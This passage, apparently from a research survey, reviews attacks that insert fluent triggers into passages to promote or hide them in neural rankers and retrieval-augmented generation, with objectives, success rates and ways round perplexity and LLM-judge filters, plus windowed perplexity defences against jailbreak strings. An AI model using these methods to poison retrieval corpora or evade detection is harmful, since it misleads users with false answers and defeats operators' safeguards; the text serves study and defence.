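The weights also did not guarantee a coherent result. In one example, the query was "what type of eruption does pavolf have" and the host passage, ranked 998, was about the Seven Years' War. The passage was probably a candidate because it describes the war's "eruption into a worldwide conflict". The full method produced the trigger "is known as torvolf", which raised the passage to rank 65. Without the fluency term, the trigger was "type known as torvolf" and the passage reached rank 6. Neither phrase relates to the war, and "torvolf" isn't a word. Limited to six words, PAT produced something closer to a garbled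 copy of the query than to a sentence that fits the passage.

Query stuffing did far better than any version of PAT. It needs no imitation model and no search, and a copied question is usually fluent. However, human readers can easily spot it, as can a spam score that counts query words. PAT is therefore useful only to an attacker who expects such a defence and will accept a much lower success rate to get past it.

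### PAT's triggers under a perplexity filter

Liu, Kang and colleagues also plotted histograms of log perplexity, computed with GPT-2, for four groups of text: genuine passages from the top ten, genuine passages from the bottom ten, triggers from the full method, and triggers from the version with no constraints. The unconstrained triggers had high perplexity, with a clear gap between them and the genuine passages. Triggers from the full method also generally had higher perplexity than genuine passages, but the two distributions overlapped considerably.

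They concluded from this that a simple perplexity filter could not stop PAT. The histograms support this only in part, because they come with no detection rates or false-positive rates, and a filter can still be useful at some thresholds when the distributions overlap in the middle. The comparison is also between six-word triggers and whole passages. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, even when a person wrote them, because a language model has very little context for the first few words of any text. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect length rather than clumsy wording.

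An operator would normally score the trigger and host passage together, which makes the trigger harder to detect. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) ran PAT with triggers of up to 12 tokens and measured the perplexity of whole passages with GPT-2. Average perplexity rose from 37.3 to 50.9 for passages that had ranked between 51 and 100, and from 50.5 to 71.4 for the lowest-ranked ones. These increases are much smaller than those from a trigger search that optimizes only for relevance, but larger than those from copying the query into the passage.

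### Letting a language model write the sentence

Chen and colleagues suspected that any search that changes tokens to raise a ranker's score will keep introducing errors, which a fluency penalty can only limit. Their method, IDEM, has a language model write complete sentences without any information from a ranker, then uses a ranker only to choose among them.

IDEM uses BART, a language model pre-trained to fill gaps in text. It gives BART the query, followed by the words "It is known that", a gap, and the host passage. BART fills the gap with text that has to make sense after the query and before the passage, so the text tends to connect the two.

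1. Sample many fillings of the gap, choosing each token at random from the 50 most likely, and discard any filling longer than 12 words. Keep up to 100 or 500 sentences.
2. Insert each sentence at every possible position in the host passage: before the first sentence, between any two sentences, and after the last. A passage of four sentences has five positions, so 500 sentences give 2,500 versions of the passage.
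3. Score each version for coherence, using the same BERT next-sentence model as PAT. For a sentence in the middle of the passage, this is the average of two probabilities: that the inserted sentence and everything after it follow from the text before, and that the rest of the passage follows from the text up to and including the inserted sentence.
4. Score each version for relevance with an imitation of the target ranker.
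5. Rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1, and keep the version with the highest value of α · coherence + (1 − α) · relevance.

The weight α sets how much relevance the attacker will give up for a better fit. Suppose one version of the trigger has a coherence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.5, and another has 0.3 and 0.95. With α at 0.5, their totals are 0.70 and 0.63, so the more coherent version scores higher. With α at 0.1, the totals are 0.54 and 0.89, so the more relevant one does. Chen and colleagues used 0.5 for passages that had ranked between 51 and 100, and 0.1 for the five lowest-ranked of about 1,000.

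In one example, the query is "what age can you wear baby on back in a carrier?" and the host passage, at rank 88, gives advice on bonding with a baby. IDEM chose "Most parents wear infant carriers around age 3, 4, and 5" from 500 candidate sentences and inserted it after the opening sentence. The passage rose to first place, and its perplexity increased from 33.9 to 36.5. PAT put "about 30 year old babies can carry baby carriers back to age" at the start of the same passage, which reached second place with a perplexity of 52.0. IDEM's sentence is grammatical and on topic but absurd as parenting advice. The method doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and a false statement on the right subject can be as predictable as a true one.

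Chen and colleagues tested the methods on MiniLM with 1,000 queries and five passages of each difficulty per query. The table shows average perplexities, measured with GPT-2 over the whole passage after the attack.

| Method | Ranks 51–100: reaching top 10 | Perplexity | Lowest-ranked: reaching top 10 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 37.3 | – | 50.5 |
| Query stuffing | 86.9% | 45.4 | 47.8% | 67.5 |
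| Search for relevance only | 81.3% | 107.9 | 61.5% | 152.5 |
| PAT | 30.6% | 50.9 | 6.2% | 71.4 |
| IDEM, up to 100 sentences | 77.9% | 36.2 | 41.4% | 54.6 |
| IDEM, up to 500 sentences | 87.4% | 36.4 | 54.3% | 54.9 |

The relevance-only search is Wang and colleagues' method. The figures for it and for query stuffing match those Bigdeli and colleagues gave a year later in *EMPRA*, so the two papers should not count as independent measurements.

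IDEM brought nearly three times as many of the higher-ranked passages into the top ten as PAT did, and almost nine times as many of the lowest-ranked ones. It also left the higher-ranked passages slightly more predictable than before the attack, because adding a sentence of likely words lowers the average perplexity. A filter that looks for unusually high perplexity over the whole passage would have almost nothing to detect. A grammar checker found fewer new errors in IDEM's passages than in those from any other attack, and human readers took them for normal text more often than PAT's.

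IDEM also depended less on the quality of the imitation model. The figures above are for an imitation trained on the target's answers to 6,837 queries. With answers to only 200 queries, the share of higher-ranked passages reaching the top ten fell to 8.5% for PAT and to 74.8% for IDEM with 500 sentences. With a ranker trained on unrelated data, it was 2.7% for PAT and 65.3% for IDEM. PAT needs gradients that point in the right direction at every word, while IDEM only needs a ranker that can pick the most relevant of several finished sentences. Almost any ranker can do this because BART is given the query and often repeats its words, which raises the relevance score.

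The quality of the writing model mattered much more. When Chen and colleagues replaced BART with a weaker model, a version of GPT-2 adapted to fill gaps, the share of higher-ranked passages reaching the top ten fell from 77.9% to 45.7%, with 100 sentences per passage. The text was also less fluent, with perplexity rising from 36.2 to 41.5. Changing the prompt from "It is known that" to "It is about that" lowered the share to 60.9%.

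Generating whole sentences was also faster. IDEM with 100 sentences took 11.3 hours to alter 5,000 passages on one graphics card, or about eight seconds each, while the search that optimized only for relevance took nearly 800 hours. All of these tests used short passages and a second-stage ranker. Chen and colleagues did not test longer documents, or whether an altered passage would still be retrieved in the first stage.

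### Rewriting the passage in steps

Large language models can edit the host passage instead of adding a sentence to it. In *Attack-in-the-Chain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented AttChain, a method that they used with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B to edit passages over five rounds. In each round, the model reads documents that currently rank above the target document and picks five that seem useful to imitate. For each of the five, it writes a new version of the target document that borrows key phrases from the higher-ranked one. The attacker submits all five versions to the ranker, keeps the one that rises furthest, and starts the next round from there. The method needs no imitation model and queries the ranker only 25 times per target document.

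The number of words that the model may change depends on how far the document has to climb:

words = 25 × (current rank − rank of the document to imitate) / original rank

When a document has risen from rank 90 to rank 60, the attack may change 15 of its words to imitate a document at rank 6. The edits become smaller as the document approaches the top.

AttChain has no separate term for fluency or coherence. It relies on the language model's ability to write, and on a prompt that asks it to integrate the borrowed phrases appropriately. On a ranker trained to reproduce ChatGPT's rankings, this was enough to bring average GPT-2 perplexity down to 38.3, compared with 43.8 for the original documents, 48.5 for IDEM and 70.8 for PAT. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, 87.5% of documents that had ranked between 30 and 60 reached the top ten, compared with 79.2% for IDEM and 72.1% for PAT. Among the five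 lowest-ranked of 100 documents, the figures were 31.6%, 21.8% and 14.9%. (PAT looks stronger here than in Chen and colleagues' tests partly because the lowest-ranked documents came from a list of 100, not 1,000.)

The choice of documents to imitate made a large difference. When the attack on a BERT ranker imitated the five top-ranked documents in turn, 23.0% of the lowest-ranked documents reached the top ten, compared with 39.1% when GPT-3.5 chose which documents to imitate. The top-ranked document may have little in common with the target document, which would make its phrases hard to fit in.

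The editing could still produce ungrammatical text. In a document on headaches that AttChain raised from rank 98 to rank 2, one sentence contains the words "With their 45 years of further research drug-based strategies and". The low average perplexity hides such errors. Both language models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer of them, so these figures may understate what the same procedure could achieve today.

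### Coherence in attacks on dense retrievers

Dense retrievers pose a different problem, because an added sentence changes the vector of the whole passage. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) studies this problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers questions from documents that a retriever finds. The attacker wants the retriever to return a document containing a false answer to a particular question. The attacker starts from the passage that already ranks first for that question, so the topic fits, but inserting the false answer can make the passage a poorer match. When Qian had a language model add one suitable sentence to the original passage, the modified passage appeared in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions.

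SilentRetrieval therefore prepares the passage before adding the sentence. It uses gradients to find promising replacements, swaps three tokens at a time, and looks for the text that maximises

similarity to the question − 0.1 × max(0, PPL − 50)

Text with a GPT-2 perplexity below 50 receives no penalty, so the search does not give up similarity to make acceptable text more predictable. Above 50, the penalty grows steadily, and the search rejects any final candidate over the limit. Qian chose 50 because about 95% of genuine passages in a set of Wikipedia text fall below it. Llama-2-7B-Chat then writes a sentence that continues the passage in its own style and states the false answer. The attack makes up to five attempts and keeps the one closest in meaning to the passage, provided the sentence implies the false answer and the whole text's perplexity stays below 50.

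With this preparation, the finished documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions in a collection of 361,000 passages. Their mean perplexity was 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages. When Qian lowered the perplexity limit from 50 to 30, the success rate fell to 76.3%, while raising the limit to 80 increased the rate only to 87.9%. Staying within the normal range of perplexity thus lowers an attacker's success rate by about 3 percentage points compared with the looser limit, and the loss grows only when the text has to be more predictable than much genuine writing.

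A separate perplexity check with a threshold of 50 flagged 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents, compared with 94.2% of those made by the method in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Just under 5% of genuine passages exceed the same threshold, so the filter flagged SilentRetrieval's documents only slightly more often than genuine passages. All the documents had passed the attacker's own check at 50, but some failed the defender's because its software split and scored the text slightly differently. The results depend on full access to the retriever. When Qian tried the same documents on five other retrievers, an average of 64.7% reached the top ten.

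An attacker who starts from a low-ranked passage on another subject can't rely on a shared topic, and changing a few words will barely move the passage's vector. Adding whole sentences moves it further. The attacker can, for example, train an imitation retriever, use it to cluster documents relevant to the query, and add text from the centre of each cluster to the host passage. These sentences are fluent because people wrote them, though they may have little to do with the host passage. A gradient-guided search can then swap words to bring the combined text closer to the query and the cluster centres. Each swap risks damaging the borrowed sentences, so the attacker would still need a perplexity limit like Qian's to keep them readable.

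### What coherence costs

In PAT's token search, the coherence term weakened fluent triggers much more at the start of a passage than at the end. At the start, adding the term cut the share of passages reaching MiniLM's top 100 from 29.4% to 15.2%. When Liu, Kang and colleagues moved the triggers to the end, adding it cut the share only from 18.4% to 17.2%. The move also reduced the unconstrained trigger's share from 33.4% to 24.0%, while full PAT did slightly better at the end than at the start. The large penalty at the start is therefore mostly the loss of the extra benefit that rankers give to text at the beginning of a passage. Attackers who avoid the beginning, where readers are most likely to notice a trigger, have already given up most of that benefit.

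When a language model writes the trigger sentence, the attacker can give coherence considerable weight with little loss in ranking. Chen and colleagues varied IDEM's coherence weight α from 0, which ignores coherence, to 1, which ignores relevance. For passages that had ranked between 51 and 100, the share reaching the top ten began to fall only when α reached 0.5. BART had generated every candidate from both the query and the passage, so even the most relevant sentences usually suited the passage fairly well. A search that builds the trigger token by token has no ready-made sentences to choose from, so it has to trade relevance for coherence at each step.

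IDEM with 500 sentences succeeded more often than the relevance-only search on the higher-ranked passages (87.4% against 81.3%), but about 7 percentage points less often on the lowest-ranked ones (54.3% against 61.5%). However, IDEM differs from PAT in more than how the text is written. It tries hundreds of finished sentences, can place them anywhere, and reuses the query's words freely, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its advantage comes from the writing itself. Query stuffing, which has no coherence, did about as well as IDEM on the higher-ranked passages, which suggests that much of IDEM's success comes from repeating the query's words.

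Language models have not fully removed the conflict between topics. For the lowest-ranked passages, IDEM's success began to fall when α reached 0.1, which is why Chen and colleagues set it so low there. The inserted sentences also raised the average perplexity of these passages from 50.5 to 54.9, but slightly lowered it for passages closer to the query.

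## Readable text that has to match many queries

IDEM, PAT and AttChain each promote a passage for one known query. Someone promoting a product or a rumour usually can't predict how people will phrase their searches, and would prefer a text that ranks well for every query on the subject. That rules out the easiest fluent trigger, a copy of the query. The attacker has to find words that suit many queries, and those words must also read like ordinary text if a filter is in place.

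### Universal token lists

Wang and colleagues searched for such words in 2022, without any fluency constraint. They averaged a BERT cross-encoder's relevance score over 200 queries and their low-ranked web pages, and looked for one list of five tokens that raised the average. The search returned "hindusim", "earthquakes", "childbirth", "tornadoes" and "Wikipedia". This list promoted pages less than tokens chosen separately for each query did. But when they searched for tokens that lowered the score, a single list of five pushed top-ranked pages down by an average of 79 places in a ranking of 100.

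Such lists are easy to spot. Any language model assigns a very low probability to five unrelated nouns in a row, one of them misspelled, although a filter that averages over a long web page could still miss them. The list also fits almost no host passage. Because the attacker puts the same five tokens into every page, an operator who finds the list once can search the whole collection for it.

### How breadth limits the score

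For a dense retriever, the cost of breadth is easy to calculate. Let v(x) be the vector of a text x. The attacker has a sample Q of the queries they expect, and wants a passage p with the highest average similarity to them:

(1/|Q|) · Σ v(q) · v(p) = v̄ · v(p)

where v̄ is the average of the query vectors. The passage therefore has to match this average, however many queries there are. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that there are two queries. If their vectors are 30 degrees apart, a passage halfway between them has a similarity of 0.97 to each. If they are 90 degrees apart, the best the attacker can do for both is 0.71, and genuine passages that answer only one of the queries may well score higher.

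Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, based an attack on this formula. It resembles HotFlip but swaps several tokens in each round. They wrote a short harmful statement, added a 100-token trigger, and put the result into a collection of 8.8 million passages. The attacker had full access to the retriever, and the triggers did not have to be fluent.

| Queries targeted | Passages added | Result |
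|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | Ranked first for every query, on all nine retrievers |
| Queries about one concept, such as Harry Potter | 10 | In the top ten for over half of unseen queries, on six of nine retrievers |
| Any query | 100 | In the top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen queries, on most retrievers |

Query stuffing, which worked very well against cross-encoders, also did worse when the passage had to match many queries. For single queries, it brought the passage into the top ten 31% to 96% of the time, depending on the retriever. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif filled the trigger with sample queries about a concept, it failed on every retriever except Contriever, which is unusually easy to attack.

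Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect attack by placing the average query vectors directly in the index, as if some text matched them exactly. Their real passages achieved most of the success of these ideal vectors, so a better search for passages would have recovered little of the loss on concept queries. The main limit for these queries was how widely their vectors were spread, even without requiring the text to be readable.

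### Low perplexity without readability

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning*, the preprint of *Adversarial Decoding*, first tested how well a perplexity filter detects unconstrained texts of this kind. They chose ten keywords, such as "spotify" and "olympics", and built one text of up to 32 tokens for each. Contriever was supposed to return each text for any query containing its keyword. The queries were ordinary MS MARCO queries with the keyword placed in front, so they had little in common besides the keyword. The search used 128 of them, and the test used 100 others.

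Under GPT-2, 99% of MS MARCO documents had a perplexity below 220, and the lowest perplexity of any HotFlip text was 1,308. A threshold between the two would catch every HotFlip text and discard at most 1% of genuine documents. These HotFlip texts were standalone documents, though, and attaching them to a long host passage would have narrowed the gap.

Attackers can get past a perplexity filter with fairly loose constraints on the trigger. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried three against the dense retriever E5, for queries about a concept. They added a GPT-2 perplexity term to the objective, restricted each replacement to the 1% of tokens that GPT-2 rated most likely, or shortened the trigger from 100 tokens to 10. All three versions kept most of their success after filtering. But the filter was lenient because its threshold was the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, which a single very odd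 passage could set. The shorter trigger probably passed because the fluent statement beside it made up more of the text, not because the trigger was more readable.

Zhang and colleagues lowered perplexity by choosing words from GPT-2's predictions. At each step, the search considered GPT-2's ten most likely next tokens and kept the partial texts whose vectors were most similar to those of the sample queries. The finished texts had perplexities within the range of genuine texts, and they reached the top ten slightly more often than HotFlip's did. They still made little sense. For example, the text for "xbox" contains "Is Xbox the new Xbox for Xboxes in a lot".

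To detect such texts, Zhang and colleagues built a filter from two large language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The filter prompts each model to say whether a text is meaningless, whether it is unintelligible, and whether it is gibberish, which gives six yes-or-no answers per text. All six answers were "yes" for every one of the low-perplexity texts. Discarding only texts with six "yes" answers removed 0% of the genuine documents.

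### Adding a naturalness score to the search

The next step was to put a similar question into the search itself. Adversarial Decoding builds a text as follows.

1. Llama-3.1-8B reads a prompt asking for a story about the keyword, followed by the text so far, and proposes its ten most likely next tokens.
2. The search adds each token in turn and has the retriever compute a vector for the longer text. It then takes the average cosine similarity to the sample queries.
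3. It asks Llama-3.1-8B "Is this text unintelligible?" and reads the model's logits (raw scores) for "Yes" and "No".
4. It adds the similarity to a naturalness score calculated from those logits, keeps the best 50 partial texts, and moves to the next token.

The naturalness score is

s_natural = z_no / (z_no + z_yes)

where z_no and z_yes are the two logits. A plain yes-or-no answer would not work because it rarely changes when the text grows by one token, so the search could not tell a small improvement from none. Suppose the logits are 20 for "No" and 18 for "Yes". The score is 20/38, or 0.526. If they are the other way round, it is 0.474. Converting the logits to probabilities with softmax would instead give 0.88 and 0.12, and this difference would swamp any difference in similarity. With the gentler score, the search prefers the clearer text if its similarity is 0.60 and the other's is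 0.64 (totals of 1.126 and 1.114), but switches to the other if that similarity rises to 0.66.

The method uses no gradients from the retriever, so the attacker only needs a service that returns vectors for texts. The method calls this service about 16,000 times for each document.

The table shows results for queries with a keyword. COLD is an earlier method that uses gradients to adjust soft words under a fluency constraint. The last three columns show how many of the attacker's texts the LLM filter caught at increasingly strict settings.

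| Method | Ranked first | In top ten | Caught, 0% of genuine text lost | Caught, 6% lost | Caught, 16% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 55% | 69% | – | – | – |
| COLD | 11% | 22% | – | – | – |
| Low perplexity only | 53% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With naturalness score | 37% | 64% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

Adding the naturalness score to the search lowered the attack's top-ten rate by 9 percentage points and its first-place rate by 16. It also made the LLM filter almost useless, because the filter had to discard about one in six genuine documents to catch 70% of the attack texts. The better language model does not explain the filter's failure. When Llama-3.1-8B proposed the words but the search left out the naturalness score, the filter caught at least 90% of the attack texts and discarded no genuine documents.

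Each detection rate rests on only ten texts, one per keyword. The share of queries for which a text reached the top ten ranged from 38% for "olympics" to 88% for "lebron james". A distinctive name may dominate the vector of any query that contains it, which would make those queries more alike and easier to match. Repeating the keyword was not enough by itself, since sentences that GPT-4o wrote with the keyword six times reached the top ten for only 8% of queries.

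### Which detectors the attacker could use

In the 2024 test, the attacker had access to one of the two detecting models, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as having access to neither. Llama-3.1-8B both guided the search and served as a judge, and the question that guided the search was one of the three that the judges answered, so the attacker had in effect practised on one of the six model-and-question pairs. The evasion did carry over to detectors that the search had never used, since GPT-4o and the other two questions were new to the attack. But Zhang and colleagues report only the combined score, which doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have done alone.

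In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues again used Llama-3.1-8B to write the attack texts and score their readability, but for the defense they used different models, Qwen3-8B for the perplexity filter and GPT-4o for the readability filter. They set the perplexity threshold so that 99% of genuine documents passed. The readability filter rejected texts that GPT-4o rated below 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, a cutoff that also excluded 3% of MS MARCO documents.

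| Method | Caught by perplexity | Caught by GPT-4o readability | In top ten, Contriever | In top ten, GTE-Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 40.0% | 81.8% | 67.0% | 41.0% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 13.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 41.0% |

BEAST, adapted here for retrieval, optimizes the same similarity without a readability score. Requiring readability lowered success by 6 points on Contriever but did not lower it on GTE-Qwen2, a newer retriever built on a large language model. The test was more realistic than the 2024 test because it used real queries containing the keyword, such as questions about Verizon or Costco. The attacker needed three documents per keyword, one for each cluster of queries.

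BEAST's text for "netflix" includes "Can Netflix Netflix be watched for Netflix prices?", while Adversarial Decoding's begins "Netflix subscribers can browse through Netflix Original TV Series", which is clearly easier to read but still repetitive. The filter's cutoff also favored Adversarial Decoding. During the search, the attack stopped rewarding readability once its own readability score reached 0.05, and in a separate check GPT-4o gave texts with that score an average rating of 2.10, just above the cutoff of 2. A stricter cutoff might have caught many more of them, but it is unknown how many genuine documents it would also have rejected. The judge also rated only readability. Each document opened with an instruction to say "I hate" or "I love" the brand, which a judge looking for manipulation would easily have found.

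Zhang and colleagues also used the method to add a suffix of about 30 tokens to existing documents, which is closer to an ordinary ranking trigger. For each of 20 misinformation articles, they generated ten queries on its topic to guide the search for a suffix, then tested the suffix on ten others. It raised the share of queries with the article in the top ten from 8.5% to 39.0% on Contriever, and from 18.0% to 48.5% on GTE-Qwen2. A readable suffix can therefore promote a document for queries across a topic, although the article still reached the top ten for fewer than half of them.

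### Text decoded from altered embeddings

Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) designed a different attack, in which the attacker knows nothing about the queries and starts from a genuine document that already ranks well. A new text with nearly the same vector as this document should appear for the same queries. The attack searches among vectors and turns the result into words only at the end.

1. The attacker trains a reconstruction model that reads the retriever's vector for each token of a document and recovers the original tokens. It gets about 99% of them right.
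2. For each target document, a small neural network learns to alter these token vectors. Its training minimizes

   L = L_MSE − min(L_CE, 5)

   where L_MSE is the average squared distance between the altered and original vectors, and L_CE measures how improbable the original words have become.
3. The reconstruction model turns the altered vectors back into text.

The two terms conflict because vectors close to the originals tend to produce the original words. The cap of 5 keeps training stable by removing the reward for further changes once the average probability of the original words falls to about 0.7% (e⁻⁵).

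The attack does not use a language model to check whether its text is fluent. Li, Lupart and colleagues suggest that the text still has low perplexity because the reconstruction model predicts each token from a vector that reflects the whole document. They measured perplexity with Llama-3.2-1B and compared the attack with HotFlip on six sets of queries, four of which are shown here.

| Collection | HotFlip: in top ten | HotFlip: perplexity | Embedding attack: in top ten | Embedding attack: perplexity |
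|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 52.7% | 59,468.5 | 32.0% | 461.7 |
| MS MARCO (2019 queries) | 68.2% | 6,032.6 | 43.4% | 188.9 |
| Wikipedia | 77.3% | 8,021.7 | 49.0% | 231.2 |
| Touché-2020 | 44.9% | 14,037.5 | 42.2% | 522.2 |

On Quora, the embedding attack's texts had less than a hundredth of the perplexity of HotFlip's, but they reached the top ten much less often. HotFlip's texts reached the top ten more often on all six sets, although the gap was smaller for the top 50. When Li, Lupart and colleagues tried the same texts on other rankers, the embedding attack usually did better than HotFlip.

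A histogram for Quora shows the new texts overlapping heavily with genuine ones, and Li, Lupart and colleagues conclude that a perplexity filter would struggle to separate them. They give no detection or false-positive rates. Quora also favours the attacker because its documents are questions averaging 11 words, and genuine texts that short often have high perplexity. The new texts for MS MARCO look easier to detect because their average perplexity of 189 under Llama is probably high for that collection. Almost all genuine MS MARCO documents scored below 220 in Zhang and colleagues' test with GPT-2, and Llama, a stronger model, should give them lower scores.

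These texts match many queries and have fairly low perplexity, but they are nonsense by design, since the training pushes them away from the original words and their meaning. Li, Lupart and colleagues did not test the attack against a filter that prompts a language model to check whether the text makes sense. Such a filter easily caught Zhang and colleagues' low-perplexity texts, so it would probably catch these too.

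### Tokens that hide a document

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, also assume that the attacker doesn't know the queries, but their attack hides documents instead of promoting them. The attacker has no access to the retriever, but can read a web page and add ten tokens to the end, as someone posting a comment might. A small language model generates likely queries for the page. The attack then chooses ten tokens that make the page less similar to the closest of these queries, while rewriting the queries to bring them closer to the page again. Rewriting the queries is meant to produce tokens that also work for queries the attacker didn't anticipate.

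The attack moderately reduced retrieval performance for six of the seven retrievers tested. For one based on Qwen1.5-7B, the average share of relevant documents in the top 25 fell from 35.8% to 28.5%.

Adding the tokens raised the perplexity of every document, but none exceeded the highest value in its original collection of about 50,000 documents. Depending on the subject, between 2.7% and 11.4% of the altered documents had a higher perplexity than the genuine document with the 100th-highest perplexity. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that perplexity detection is ineffective. A filter set at that threshold would miss most altered documents, but it would flag only about 0.2% of genuine ones, so it would flag altered documents at least 13 times as often. The results don't show how many altered documents a filter would catch at a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%.

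The altered documents stay within the normal range because ten improbable tokens barely change the average of a long text. In one example, an article on ageing with more than 7,000 characters ends in programming terms such as "ArgumentOutOfRangeException" and "lineno", which a reader who got that far would immediately recognize as gibberish.

Hiding a document across many queries is also easier than promoting it across many. To hide it, the attacker only has to move its vector away from its topic, and many directions will do, whereas promoting it requires moving the vector close to a particular group of queries. In a small test, Li and colleagues reversed their attack to promote one randomly chosen economics document for unrelated queries. The share of queries for which it appeared in the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

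### When the text has to match any query

Of these works, only the 2024 preprint measures both readability and promotion for queries with no keyword or topic in common. Zhang and colleagues grouped 50,000 MS MARCO queries into 500 clusters, wrote one text for each cluster, and tested all 500 texts on 1,000 queries.

| Method | A text in top ten | A text in top 100 | Caught by LLM filter, 0% of genuine text lost | Caught, 9% lost |
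|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity only | 25% | 58% | 60% | 95% |
| With naturalness score | 8% | 30% | 0% | 57% |

The naturalness score reduced success in the top ten by two thirds here, compared with about an eighth for queries with a keyword. The naturalness version also kept only ten partial texts at a time, and this narrower search may explain some of the loss, but probably not most of it. In the keyword test, narrowing the search from 50 partial texts to ten lowered success only from 64% to 57%. A cluster may contain queries on several subjects, and a readable text of 32 tokens has little room to cover them, while a disordered one can mention a word from each.

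HotFlip reached the top ten for just 1% of queries in this test, but this is weak evidence about unconstrained attacks. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas had much better results with HotFlip on Contriever, using ten longer passages and a wider choice of replacements. Zhang and colleagues' version was probably too weak to show how much requiring fluency reduces an attack's success on broad queries.

Readable text has therefore ranked highly for many queries at once when the queries share a keyword and, to a lesser extent, when they share a topic. For queries in general, an attacker needed 500 documents to reach the top ten for 8%, even on a retriever that Ben-Tov and Sharif found unusually vulnerable. The 2026 version of *Adversarial Decoding* covers only queries with a shared keyword or topic, so it doesn't show whether a stronger language model or longer texts would improve results for queries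 in general.

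## How perplexity filters work and what they miss

Most of the perplexity results so far come from the simplest filter, in which GPT-2 scores a whole passage and the operator discards it if the average is too high. An operator can also use a different scoring model, score the passage in short windows, or change how the threshold is set and which texts it is set on. These choices can greatly change how many triggers the filter catches, but they help much less when the attacker's text is as predictable as genuine text.

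### The scoring model

Much of the design of perplexity filters comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. In 2023 an attack called GCG used a gradient search to find 20-token strings that did this when added to a request. The strings were gibberish, and when Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters against them in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, the filters caught practically all of them.

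Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on five chatbots, each time computing perplexity with the chatbot being protected. They set every threshold by the same rule, but the false-positive rates still varied widely. The filter wrongly flagged 2.7% of a set of ordinary instructions with Falcon and 11.1% with Vicuna.

Researchers who test ranking triggers usually score them with GPT-2, which may give genuine text a higher perplexity than a stronger model would. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a method for recognising machine-written text, uses perplexity from GPT-Neo, a larger model trained on more varied text. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 raised the false-positive rate by about 6 percentage points and made the method less reliable on text in other languages. A stronger scoring model would therefore probably flag less genuine text, but it would also give fluent triggers lower perplexity.

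### Whole passages and windows

An average over a whole passage can hide a short trigger. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, of which 94 are ordinary text with a mean negative log-probability of 3. On its own, such text has a perplexity of exp(3), or about 20. The other six tokens are a trigger with a mean of 9, which means the language model gives each of them a probability of about 1 in 8,000. For the whole passage,

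(94 × 3 + 6 × 9) / 100 = 3.36, and exp(3.36) ≈ 29

A perplexity of 29 is unremarkable, so a whole-text filter would let the passage through.

Jain and colleagues introduced a windowed filter to deal with this. It divides the text into short chunks, scores each one separately, and flags the text if any chunk exceeds the threshold. If a ten-token window contains the whole trigger and four ordinary tokens, then

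(4 × 3 + 6 × 9) / 10 = 6.6, and exp(6.6) ≈ 735

The other windows still score about 20, so the trigger now stands out clearly.

The result depends on where the windows begin. If they don't overlap, a boundary can cut the trigger in half, leaving three of its tokens in each of two windows. Both windows then have a mean of 4.8 and a perplexity of only 122. With six-token triggers and ten-token windows, half of the possible starting positions split the trigger. Overlapping windows solve this with little extra computation, because the language model still computes each token's probability only once.

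Jain and colleagues tried windows of various lengths on strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and found that a window of 10 tokens worked best on average. They also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and adds a perplexity term to the search. With a weight of 0.1 on that term, the strings nearly always passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the strings from 20 tokens to 10 raised the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%, and the share that produced a jailbreak from 32% to 52%.

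They concluded that the search methods of the time struggled to produce attacks that both succeeded and had low perplexity. Ranking is easier to attack fluently because a sentence that repeats the query's words can be fluent and still raise a passage's score, as IDEM's sentences did.

Other designs look for variation within a text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found whole-text perplexity ineffective, so its filter splits each text into two chunks and measures the difference between their perplexities. If the trigger in the example fell entirely within one half, that half would have a perplexity of 41 and the other 20. The filter also checks the higher of the two values, because gibberish in both halves would produce little difference. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses no windows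 and looks for individual tokens that are improbable in their context.

Scoring by window also increases the risk of false positives in long documents, because one window above the threshold is enough to flag a document and long documents have more windows. Suppose one genuine window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold. If these windows occur independently, the filter will flag about 1% of genuine documents with 10 windows and nearly 10% of those with 100. In practice they probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the difference smaller. An operator who uses one threshold for documents of all lengths will still discard a larger share of the long ones.

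### Genuine text with high perplexity

A text can have high perplexity for many reasons other than manipulation. For example, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity on the sentence "This film is good" rises from 137 to 1,045 when a typing error turns the last word into "goodd". A filter that scores text in short windows is particularly sensitive to such errors, because a short window is about as long as this four-word sentence.

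In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 prompts produced by GCG and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the GCG prompts, especially single words and short phrases that contained code, mathematics, unusual symbols, misspellings or words from other languages.

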